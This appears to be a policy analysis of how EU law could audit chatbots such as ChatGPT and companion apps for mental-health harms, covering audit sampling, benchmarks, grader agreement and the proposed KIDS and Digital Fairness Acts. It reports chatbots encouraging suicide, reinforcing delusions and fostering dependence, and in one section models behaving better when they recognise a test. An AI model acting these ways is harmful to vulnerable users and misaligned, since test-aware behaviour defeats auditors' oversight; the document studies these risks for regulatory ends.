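Of the five, only experiments can properly show whether a feature causes harm. The delegated regulation lists the results of A/B tests among the data that vetted researchers can request, so they could ask what happened when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory for some users. But Article 40 does not let them order a new experiment. If OpenAI measured only whether people came back the next day, it would have no data to share on whether they felt better.

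A researcher would therefore need OpenAI's cooperation to add questions about well-being to a test. Users would have to consent, or the company could repeat Facebook's mistake of experimenting on users' emotions without asking them. The company could be persuaded to cooperate if the Commission pressed it for proof that its safeguards work.

Researchers would probably do best to start by requesting the results of experiments that OpenAI has already run, along with aggregate statistics for context. Neither requires them to read anyone's conversations. If the results suggested that a feature was harmful, researchers would have a much stronger case for reading conversations in a secure room, because they could explain exactly which ones they needed and why.

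### Advertisements beside private conversations

Article 39 of the DSA requires a very large service to publish a searchable repository of the advertisements it has shown, which researchers can use without applying for access. X's repository lacked clear information about what the advertisements contained and who paid for them. TikTok has made binding commitments to show each advertisement in full, including its links, and to update its repository within 24 hours, according to *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). These commitments give some idea of what the Commission may expect from OpenAI.

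The hardest question is how much OpenAI must reveal about why an advertisement appeared. Advertisers on ChatGPT write "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their products might be relevant. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* explains that these hints guide the matching but are not exact rules. The system also considers the user's current conversation, the advertisement, the advertiser's bid and, if the user allows personalisation, some information from elsewhere in ChatGPT.

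Olaizola Rosenblat thinks OpenAI should publish the hints that advertisers write, because they would show whether companies can ask to appear beside talk of health symptoms or personal troubles. A company that sells sleep trackers, for example, might write "people who lie awake worrying". But Article 39 requires disclosure of the main parameters only when an advertisement is meant for "one or more particular groups of recipients", and OpenAI could argue that a hint describes a conversation rather than a group of people.

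This argument has some support in the wording, but it is rather artificial. People who lie awake worrying are a group, even if only for one night, and the company wrote the hint to reach them. The Commission could settle the matter in guidelines, as Olaizola Rosenblat proposes.

OpenAI already prohibits the most alarming examples. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar advertisements from conversations that involve a suicide crisis, significant mental distress, grief, loneliness or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI also generally prohibits advertisements for healthcare and medicine outside the United States. It may still allow advertisements for wearable devices and fitness equipment that make no medical claims, so the sleep tracker could be acceptable.

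Legal limits on such advertising are less certain. The DSA prohibits online platforms from using sensitive data, such as health data, to profile people for advertising. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that the ban applies even if a company has a valid legal basis for using the data. But the ban refers to online platforms, so it may not cover ChatGPT. General data protection law would still apply, though OpenAI might deny that matching an advertisement to the topic of a conversation is profiling.

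Publishing the hints would show what advertisers wanted, but not where their advertisements appeared. OpenAI's safeguards might have kept the sleep tracker advertisement from reaching an anxious user, or they might have failed and let it appear under a message about despair. To find out, a vetted researcher could ask how often advertisements appeared in conversations that OpenAI's systems later identified as sensitive.

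The same request could produce evidence about mental health more generally. To keep advertisements out of these conversations, OpenAI has to detect grief, loneliness and emotional dependence while people are talking. If it keeps records of what it detects, it could count how often each problem occurs among users who see advertisements, and it would struggle to tell a coordinator that it has no such data.

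## How an auditor could test a chatbot's mental-health risk

OpenAI's auditor would need the same records of distressed conversations, and could get them more easily than a researcher, because the DSA requires a company to give its auditor access to its data. But the law doesn't specify how to test a chatbot's treatment of people in distress. The example below illustrates one step of such an audit, for the risk that ChatGPT responds badly to suicidal users. Its figures are assumptions, except for OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

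### Defining the failure and setting a benchmark

The auditor must first decide which replies count as failures. One starting point is VERA-MH, a scoring guide from the mental health company Spring Health. Raters use it to judge whether a chatbot notices a possible suicide risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, keeps the conversation supportive and respects the limits of AI. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tried it on 90 simulated conversations. An AI judge gave half of them the worst mark on one criterion because the chatbot had not clearly asked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. An auditor who used the whole guide would treat failing to ask this question and describing a suicide method as equally serious.

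A narrower definition would be easier to defend. In this example, ChatGPT fails a user if it encourages suicide or agrees that suicide makes sense, helps with a method, discourages the user from telling anyone, or ignores a clear statement of intent. A bare refusal also counts as a failure, so that OpenAI could not pass by making ChatGPT refuse to respond whenever someone mentions death.

The auditor then needs to measure how many of the people who showed signs of suicidal intent in a given week received at least one failing reply. This is better than measuring the share of replies that fail, which would make the problem look small. If each reply to a suicidal user had a 1% chance of failing, someone who received 50 such replies in a week would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one failure. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses a more lenient rule,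 which gives a chatbot full credit if it recognises the risk in 60% of a user's risky messages, provided it never misses one about planning or attempting suicide.

Suppose OpenAI proposes a maximum failure rate of 5% as its benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives a figure of 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people. The company could therefore meet its benchmark while failing 60,000 people a week. The DSA does not specify whether that is acceptable.

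The performance of other chatbots could help the auditor decide. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians wrote the user's side. The best model met 74.6% of the clinicians' criteria for calming a crisis, and the median model met 46.0%. A company with a median model would find it hard to argue that doing better was impossible. However, the best model's replies were more than twice the typical length, and longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria.

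### Finding the right conversations

To estimate a failure rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with the usual 95% confidence, the auditor needs this many true cases:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Only 0.15% of users are true cases, so the auditor would have to sample about 1.2 million users at random to find them, and no team of clinicians could read all their conversations. The auditor therefore has to use a detector, software that flags conversations with signs of suicidal intent, and OpenAI already has one.

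Suppose the detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of true cases, and 99.9% specificity, meaning it correctly ignores 99.9% of everyone else. Among a million users in one week, it would produce these results:

| | Suicidal signs | No suicidal signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 999 | 2,349 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 997,501 | 997,651 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

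Because true cases are so rare, the detector is right about only 57% of the people it flags. It is still very useful because it narrows the auditor's search to about 3,200 users, 1,825 of whom are true cases. If three clinicians each spent 15 minutes on every flagged user, the review would take about 2,400 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work, which OpenAI could easily afford.

But the auditor now depends on the company being audited. Sekwenz and colleagues note that under the delegated regulation, auditors must choose their samples "without interference by the audited provider". Even a detector built in good faith can bias the result, because the detector and the chatbot may miss the same users. Both can easily recognise the risk when a user writes "I want to kill myself", but they may miss it when a user gives away a cat. If ChatGPT failed 3% of the 1,350 users the detector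 found but half of the 150 it missed, the true failure rate would be 7.7%. An auditor who looked only at flagged users would report 3% and pass the company.

The auditor therefore also has to sample unflagged users. If clinicians check n of them at random and find no true cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that true cases make up less than about 3/n of all unflagged users. Finding none among 3,000 would give an upper limit of 0.1%. That would still allow for almost 1,000 missed cases in a million users, and the detector might be finding little more than half of all cases. To lower the limit to 150 missed cases, the clinicians would have to check 20,000 unflagged users and find no cases. If 150 really had been missed, they would probably find about three in that sample.

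The auditor could get an estimate with less work by checking a larger share of the users whom the detector almost flagged, then adjusting the estimate to account for oversampling them. The auditor would still need to check some users with very low scores, because the detector might miss a whole type of message, such as suicidal messages in Maltese.

### Giving an opinion

Suppose the clinicians have now graded 1,825 true cases. The auditor could reach three different results:

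| Users with a failure | Estimated rate | 95% range | Result against the 5% benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 3.0% | 2.2% to 3.8% | Met, unless the missed cases change the picture |
| 91 | 5.0% | 4.0% to 6.0% | Unclear, so the auditor needs a larger sample |
| 128 | 7.0% | 5.8% to 8.2% | Not met |

The auditor should not give the unclear result a "positive with comments" opinion, because that opinion means the company complied. Meeting the benchmark would also not be enough for a positive opinion if the auditor thought 5% was too lenient or the company had ignored an obvious improvement.

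The closest real example comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied 20,000 conversations from users who had consented to research. An AI judge flagged conversations with signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and psychologists read the flagged ones that Ash's own classifier had missed. They confirmed risk in 80 of these. Ash had still given crisis resources in 77, and the three in which it had not all concerned self-harm.

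The company reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 sessions the judge flagged. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions, and excluding them raises the rate to at least 0.56%. Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag, so the researchers rightly call their figure a lower bound. They also checked only whether Ash offered crisis resources, not how well it responded. Even so, this is much better evidence than a list of safety policies, and OpenAI could run the same kind of test on a larger scale.

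### Tests with simulated users

An auditor could use simulated users to test how a new model will behave, which past conversations cannot show. Researchers ran many such tests in 2026. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but that most were still too willing to help with a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

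Rein and colleagues also found that models are better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless replies but 71.4% of all criteria, weighted by importance. Even when models fully recognised a crisis, 35.3% of the time they missed at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming the right crisis service. However, 94.5% of a sample of these conversations included some route to human help. One model sometimes gave no reply at all, in 34.2% of conversations where the user became more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

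A single overall score can hide such faults, because a chatbot can be warm and well informed yet hardly ask whether someone is in danger. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models with 200 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, while scores for exploring the patient's risk ranged from 22 to 93.

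*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to delusions, using real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The researchers gave each model part of a conversation and graded its next reply. In the original transcripts, written mostly by GPT-4o, 86.2% of replies showed delusion-related behaviour, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. But when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its rate was only 50.3%. They had picked passages where the original replies were bad, so the same model was likely to do better on a second try. OpenAI's own tests, built around earlier models' failures, may exaggerate improvement in the same way.

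Dependence is harder to test. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 turns. According to their main AI judge's scores, six of the eight chatbots encouraged attachment significantly more than they did in ordinary conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) covers more specific behaviours, such as using pet names, claiming to have feelings and encouraging secrecy from parents. These behaviours are easier to grade than dependence, but a chatbot could avoid all of them and still become someone's only confidant.

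Most of these test conversations are far too short. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes another test that stopped after ten turns, while Dohnány and colleagues note that some real conversations last for days. Length affects how models respond. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to conversations with suicidal users, a model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Rein and colleagues had testers deliberately provoke one model in 20 longer conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 of them contained at least one violation.

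Another problem is that Rein and colleagues used English and assumed American crisis services. They warn against treating the scores as evidence of safety elsewhere. A chatbot could do well on their test and still give someone in Belgium an American helpline number.

### Whether the graders agree

Clinicians are expensive, so most researchers have another language model grade the replies and check a sample of its grades against human grades. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The K-Bench figures are percentages of agreement, which include agreement by chance.

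| Test | Whose grades the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| VERA-MH | AI judge with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |
| DistressBench | Clinicians with each other, on the final reply | 0.64 |
| DistressBench | Clinicians with each other, on each turn | About 0.03 |
| DelusionEval | AI judge with people | 0.57 |
| K-Bench | Clinicians with each other, on how severe a suicide risk was | 65.7% |
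| K-Bench | AI judge with the clinicians' consensus, on the same question | 77.5% |

The clinicians in the DistressBench study usually agreed on whether a conversation ended well, but hardly at all on where it had started to go wrong. An auditor could therefore report how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users but be unable to say when in a conversation its safeguards begin to weaken. Bentley and colleagues found that the most common disagreement between clinicians was one choosing the best mark and the other the worst.

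An AI judge can agree well with clinicians overall and still give a misleading failure rate. The judges that Bentley and colleagues tested caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that clinicians rated highly harmful. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable conversations. If the true failure rate is 5%, the judge will report a rate of 8.75%, and more than half of the failures it reports will be false. Clinicians would have to check every reported failure and a sample of the conversations the judge passes.

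The choice of judge can also change the result. Singh and colleagues used two judges, which broadly agreed on which chatbots were better or worse. But the judges reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons that tested whether a chatbot encouraged attachment more than in ordinary conversation. The auditor should fix the judge in advance, because a company that could choose one after seeing the results could often get the conclusion it wanted.

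### When a model recognises a test

A test is less useful if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. None of these tests concerned mental health, and many had obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Simulated patients may be harder to spot, although clinicians found those in the VERA-MH study repetitive and rated their communication style as only somewhat realistic.

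Models that say they are being tested often behave more safely, according to research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Knowing about a test may also affect a model that doesn't mention it. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that any chatbot suspected a test, which is mildly reassuring, but a chatbot could have suspected one without showing it. Companies could also train models on published tests. Vowels and colleagues keep their test materials secret to prevent this, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the materials.

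Williams and colleagues avoid much of this problem by replaying real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. The model classified these conversations as tests about as rarely as it did ordinary use. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But one behaviour was 21 times more common than predicted.

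An auditor could ask OpenAI to replay past conversations with suicidal users on each new model before releasing it. The replay would not show how a user would have responded to the new reply, or what the model would have said an hour later. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, which some people may use to discuss suicide.

### What happens to the users

None of these tests measures whether users were better off afterwards. A reply can fail a sensible rule and still help someone, and even a perfect reply can achieve nothing. Rein and colleagues say they do not claim that their scores predict harm in real life. In one of the three failures that Stamatis and colleagues counted, Ash did not give crisis resources to a user who wanted to self-harm, but the user later wrote that the urge had gone away after the conversation. One comment proves little, and the user might have felt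 better anyway.

A staged rollout would provide better evidence than a comparison of all users before and after a new safeguard, since something else that affects mental health, such as exam season, could start in the same week. OpenAI could give the safeguard to a randomly chosen tenth of users in the first month, half in the second and everyone in the third.

OpenAI would have to measure the safeguard's effects outside the chat, because people who stopped mentioning suicide to ChatGPT might still feel just as bad. With users' consent, researchers could ask people with and without the safeguard about suicidal thoughts, sleep, time with friends and whether they had sought help. The researchers would also have to follow up with people who stopped using ChatGPT, who might have recovered or become much worse.

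Some outcomes can be studied with a manageable number of people. If 10% of suicidal users normally contacted a helpline or professional within a month, and a safeguard raised this to 12%, a trial would need answers from about 3,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. Deaths are much harder to study. If one user in 10,000 died by suicide in a year, detecting a 10% reduction would require following about 15 million people in each group for the whole year. An auditor would therefore have to rely mostly on outcomes that come earlier and happen more often.

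Three months is also too short to study dependence. For a feature such as a warmer personality, OpenAI could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for a year, because doing so would not withhold protection from anyone.

### Updates between audits

A yearly audit can be out of date before the auditor finishes it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an update released seven weeks after the August 2025 version of GPT-5 greatly improved the model's scores on OpenAI's mental health tests. An auditor who had tested the August version would have described a chatbot that most people no longer used.

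The next change to a chatbot could make it less safe. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, delusion-related replies rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o before falling to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes that model, released in September 2026, as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations. But OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. Behaviour can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed its instructions to the model.

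A yearly average would hide a bad update. If ChatGPT failed 3% of suicidal users for 48 weeks and 20% for the four weeks after an update, its yearly failure rate would be 4.3%, which meets the 5% benchmark. The auditor should therefore report each major version separately and look for sudden changes from week to week.

The auditor could also check whether OpenAI tests each update properly. Before launch, the company would run a fixed set of tests and predict the failure rate by replaying recent conversations. It would then measure the actual rate a few weeks after launch. At the end of the year, the auditor would compare the predictions with the results and repeat some of the tests. This process would help decide whether an update was important enough to need its own risk assessment before launch.

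### Who could do the audit

For this work, an accountancy firm would need psychiatrists or psychologists to define the failures, statisticians to design the samples, engineers to test the detector, and clinicians who speak the users' languages and know which crisis services are available in each country. Sekwenz and colleagues note that such expertise can be hard to find, especially for a new law with no shared standards.

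Keeping the test independent may be even harder, because many of the people who know how to test chatbots for mental health risks work for companies with an interest in the results. Bentley and several colleagues work for Spring Health, Stamatis for the maker of Ash, and some of the researchers behind K-Bench for another mental health company, Kivira Health. One of the K-Bench researchers has since moved to OpenAI. Their work is useful and they disclose these jobs, but OpenAI's auditor should not hire graders who sell a competing chatbot or hope to work for OpenAI. The auditor could also hide from the graders which company's model wrote each reply, as Bentley and colleagues did, and publish the scoring guide so that other clinicians could challenge it.

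## Companion apps below the size threshold and the proposed EU KIDS Act

Character.AI and Replika are not very large services under the DSA, so their makers do not have to pay for an audit of this kind, submit a yearly risk assessment to the Commission, or give data to vetted researchers. Yet people use both apps for the long, personal conversations that are hardest to test. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a summary of a European Parliament briefing, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note that both apps have grown rapidly and that the EU has no specific law on AI companions.

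Reliable counts of either app's EU users are hard to find. Online platforms and search engines must publish their EU user numbers every six months, but a company that considers its chatbot to be neither might not publish any.

Even a companion app with 60 million EU users could escape designation if it never searched the web and never spread users' content to the public. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) placed such chatbots in a "regulatory grey zone". An app that let users publish their own characters might count as a platform, for the same reason that ChatGPT's custom GPTs might. If so, it would have to protect minors under Article 28 of the DSA, which exempts only micro and small enterprises, but below the size threshold it would not have to assess risks to adults.

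### How a smaller app can do more harm

The threshold of 45 million measures how many people a service reaches in a month. It ignores how long they stay, how much they confide and how badly the service could hurt them. These invented figures show how it can pick out the less harmful of two services:

| | General chatbot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in the EU | 45 million | 2 million |
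| Share of users seriously harmed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| People seriously harmed | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| Large enough for designation? | Yes | No |

Time spent per user can differ as much as the number of users. Three million people who each talk to a companion app for 90 minutes a day spend as many total hours on it as 45 million people who each use a chatbot for six minutes a day.

Some evidence suggests that people use companions more than they would like. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Among those who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they wanted, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. Half of the regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of everyone surveyed. Galissaire warns that the first result does not establish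 addiction and the second does not establish cause, since unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. These results justify a closer look, but the DSA does not require the makers of small apps to take one.

The best argument for a threshold is cost. A company with 20 employees cannot pay for the specialists that a thorough audit of ChatGPT would need. But a lighter assessment could be enough to find the worst problems in a small app. If an app harmed one user in 200, a survey of 2,000 users would probably include about ten of them, though it would probably miss a harm that affected one in 10,000.

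European authorities can already use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against companion apps of any size. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million under the GDPR and faulted its age checks. But the GDPR governs how a company handles personal data, so a company could fix its age checks and still sell a companion that begs lonely adults not to leave.

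### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, short for "EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". The Act is meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems, according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. In July, Brandstätter (2026) wrote in *Broad range of digital services to face EU under-13 access curbs* that an expert report for Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had suggested looking beyond social media to AI companions, games and app stores.

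The strictest age limits would apply to social networks and video-sharing services. Children under 13 generally could not have their own account. At 13 and 14, they could have a "mini-account" that a parent sets up, limited to an hour a day according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. From 15, they could open an account themselves.

Chatbots have no such minimum age. Article 14 of the proposal instead regulates how they behave. It covers both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use, so it would probably reach ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, and Galissaire describe its main duties:

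- A provider must avoid designs and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it.
- The provider must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards.
- Parents must be able to enable and control access for children under 13.
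- A social network, video service or game may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and must make it easy to opt out.

The proposed rule would not ban emotional engagement or companionship, so it is narrower than Virkkunen's statement that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. A chatbot could still comfort a 15-year-old after an argument with her mother. It would be more likely to break the rule if it told her that nobody else understood her, or acted hurt when she left to meet a friend.

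Between these examples, Roeingh sees a large grey area. A chatbot can seem like a friend just by being consistently warm and agreeable. That may result from its training, which Article 14 does not expressly cover. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. If the final law listed specific behaviours that testers can already grade, such as claiming to have feelings, small companies would know better what to avoid.

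The evidence supports the rule on simulated relationships better than the rule on memory. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour affects adults more than its memory does, though memory may matter more to children. The Commission also wants to limit memory because it can reinforce harmful patterns over time. The experiments on sycophancy support this concern, at least for some models.

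The safety exception would probably allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries, but legislators would need to define it carefully. Otherwise, a company could claim that almost any detail about a lonely child is relevant to safety.

### Assessment, audit and enforcement

The duty to assess risks before release would fill part of the gap the DSA leaves. But dependence can take months to form, so a company may find it only by monitoring users after release. Roeingh notes that micro and small enterprises are exempt from that monitoring. Under the EU's usual definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A company that rents its language model from a larger one could stay below these limits and still have hundreds of thousands of users. For the monitoring duty, the proposal would then replace the threshold based on users with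 one based on company size.

Accounts differ on how much of the proposal applies to smaller services. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, describes the proposal as covering very large online platforms, which would leave out companion apps. Roeingh and Galissaire describe Article 14 as applying to chatbots that minors can use, without that limit. Their reading is more convincing because the proposal's exemption for small enterprises would have little purpose if the rules covered only the largest services.

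LaCasse may still be right that the heavier checks apply only to very large services. The companies running those services would submit compliance plans to the Commission and have an independent auditor examine new products. The Commission could then order corrections. It would have 90 days to finish an investigation, compared with the 32½ months it took to reach a preliminary finding on TikTok's rabbit holes. It could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

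If these checks apply only to very large services, the maker of a small companion app would assess its own product without an outside auditor. *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, welcomes the inclusion of chatbots but calls for protections to be "independently verified". None of these accounts mentions a right for researchers to obtain a companion app's data, like the one in Article 40 of the DSA. Without an audit or outside research, a regulator might not learn that a companion app is badly designed until someone complains or dies.

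Different authorities would enforce different parts of the Act. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) places social networks, video services, gaming platforms and app stores under the DSA's enforcement system, and companion apps and general chatbots under the AI Act's. Data protection authorities would keep their own powers. The authority checking whether ChatGPT made teenagers dependent might therefore be different from the team checking its DSA risk assessment, though both would need much of the same evidence. The proposal would require the authorities to coordinate.

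The KIDS Act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, can still change it. Members of Parliament may want stricter rules on access to AI companions. Before the Act was proposed, a parliamentary committee called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions unless parents consent (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The full Parliament then adopted a non-binding resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 82 (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025).

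### The Digital Fairness Act

The KIDS Act would do little for most adults, but the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would cover consumers of all ages. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA's similar ban covers only online platforms, so it may not protect ChatGPT's users. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. The ban comes with a list of practices that are always unfair, which the Commission could extend.

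Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten banned practices, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion app that showed three screens pleading with a user not to cancel a subscription would probably break the second ban. If the chatbot sent messages urging a user to stay after they had said goodnight, the company might argue that the messages were part of the conversation, not the interface. That distinction would be rather artificial in a product that is almost entirely conversation, but the final text should make clear whether the ban covers such messages.

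The proposal also makes it easier for authorities to challenge designs that keep people talking, even if those people have not bought anything. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that it treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects from unfair pressure.

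Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 deals with addictive features and names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and certain interactions with AI. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on a leaked draft, the AI interactions include those with systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong use.

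The Digital Fairness Act would therefore cover emotional attachment mainly as a way of keeping people on a service. If a companion app made a man feel guilty about logging off, Article 17 might apply. If he talked to it for only 20 minutes a day but had stopped seeing his friends because of it, an authority would struggle to show that the design encouraged excessive use.

### An off switch for affection

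Article 17 requires companies to let users turn off most addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, thinks this leaves too much of the work to users and could lead to confusing settings and repeated choices, like those of cookie banners. The Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet 58% of the respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in.

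An off switch is even less likely to help someone who is attached to a chatbot. A person annoyed by autoplay has a reason to look for the setting, but someone who loves their companion would have to choose to make it colder, and may feel that they are ending a relationship. A protective default would work better for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which most people don't open in search of a partner. It would make less sense for Replika, which people download for companionship. There it might be better to ban particular behaviour, such as guilt-tripping users who leave, and still allow the app to be affectionate.

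ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, objects to the whole idea of addictive design. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these design features cause addiction, and that a rule against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover an engaging book. A law can address harmful design without a recognised diagnosis, as the Commission assumes in its cases against TikTok and Meta. But ITIF is right that heavy use is not harmful in itself. Requiring an off switch for these features is modest enough to justify on uncertain evidence, though banning them would need stronger proof.

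### Fixed rules and adults in distress

Both proposals would set fixed rules for services far below the DSA's size threshold. The DSA instead requires the largest services to look for any serious risk and decide how to reduce it, a difference that matters most for adults.

| | DSA duties for very large services | KIDS Act proposal | Digital Fairness Act proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Designated platforms and search engines | Chatbots that minors can use | All traders that deal with consumers |
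| Adults in distress | Covered if the consequences may be serious | Covered only until the provider establishes that they are over 18 | Covered as consumers |
| Emotional attachment | The company assesses the risk and chooses safeguards | The company avoids designs likely to cause dependency | The company offers an off switch for features that encourage excessive use |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Audits for very large services, by LaCasse's account | Investigations by consumer authorities or the Commission |

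Fixed rules are easier to check. A tester with a 14-year-old's account could find out in an afternoon whether a companion app uses something she told it the day before, without comparing the mental health of thousands of users. Fixed rules can also work faster, as Temu's agreement under consumer protection rules suggests.

But fixed rules cover only the problems legislators foresaw. Suppose the man in Ghent who lost his job had spent his night using a small companion app. The KIDS Act's safeguards would apply by default until the app established that he was an adult. Under the Digital Fairness Act, authorities could take his vulnerability into account if his misfortune were of "such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the man might have trouble meeting the test of impaired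 judgment, because people who are lonely or exhausted can often judge quite well in most areas of life.

Even if he met it, neither proposal's specific rules for adults would clearly cover the app's worst failure, which was agreeing that his family would be better off without him. That reply did not simulate a relationship, trick him into buying anything or necessarily keep him online. An authority might be able to call it an unfair commercial practice. A DSA risk assessment could cover it, because the assessment starts from the possible harm instead of a list of designs. For adults, the proposals are therefore a poor substitute for assessing how a chatbot responds in a crisis.

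The Digital Fairness Act would help adults more clearly with advertising. Article 12 would ban traders from using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health data, to target advertisements. This would extend the DSA's ban beyond online platforms and could cover ChatGPT. The Commission's impact assessment had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal omits this ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

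Fines under this proposal could also reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposal would apply 12 months after entering into force. As of 12 November, neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on it, so adults will not benefit from it soon.

### Age checks and lost access

The KIDS Act depends on providers knowing which users are children. Euractiv reports that social networks would have to verify the age of people opening new accounts, while chatbots could use looser methods, such as inferring age from behaviour or bank card information. On a companion app, a user's behaviour consists mostly of private conversations, so a company that infers age from behaviour might have to analyse personal disclosures.

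It would also make mistakes. If an app wrongly treated 5% of its 2 million adult users as minors, 100,000 people would lose the app's memory of their earlier conversations unless they proved their age. As an alternative, the Commission offers its own age verification app, which would tell a service only whether the user is old enough. But CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, warns that age checks and records linking children to parents would attract cybercriminals. LaCasse reports that Agustín Reyna, the director of BEUC, also thinks children need better protection but says that age verification is "not a silver bullet".

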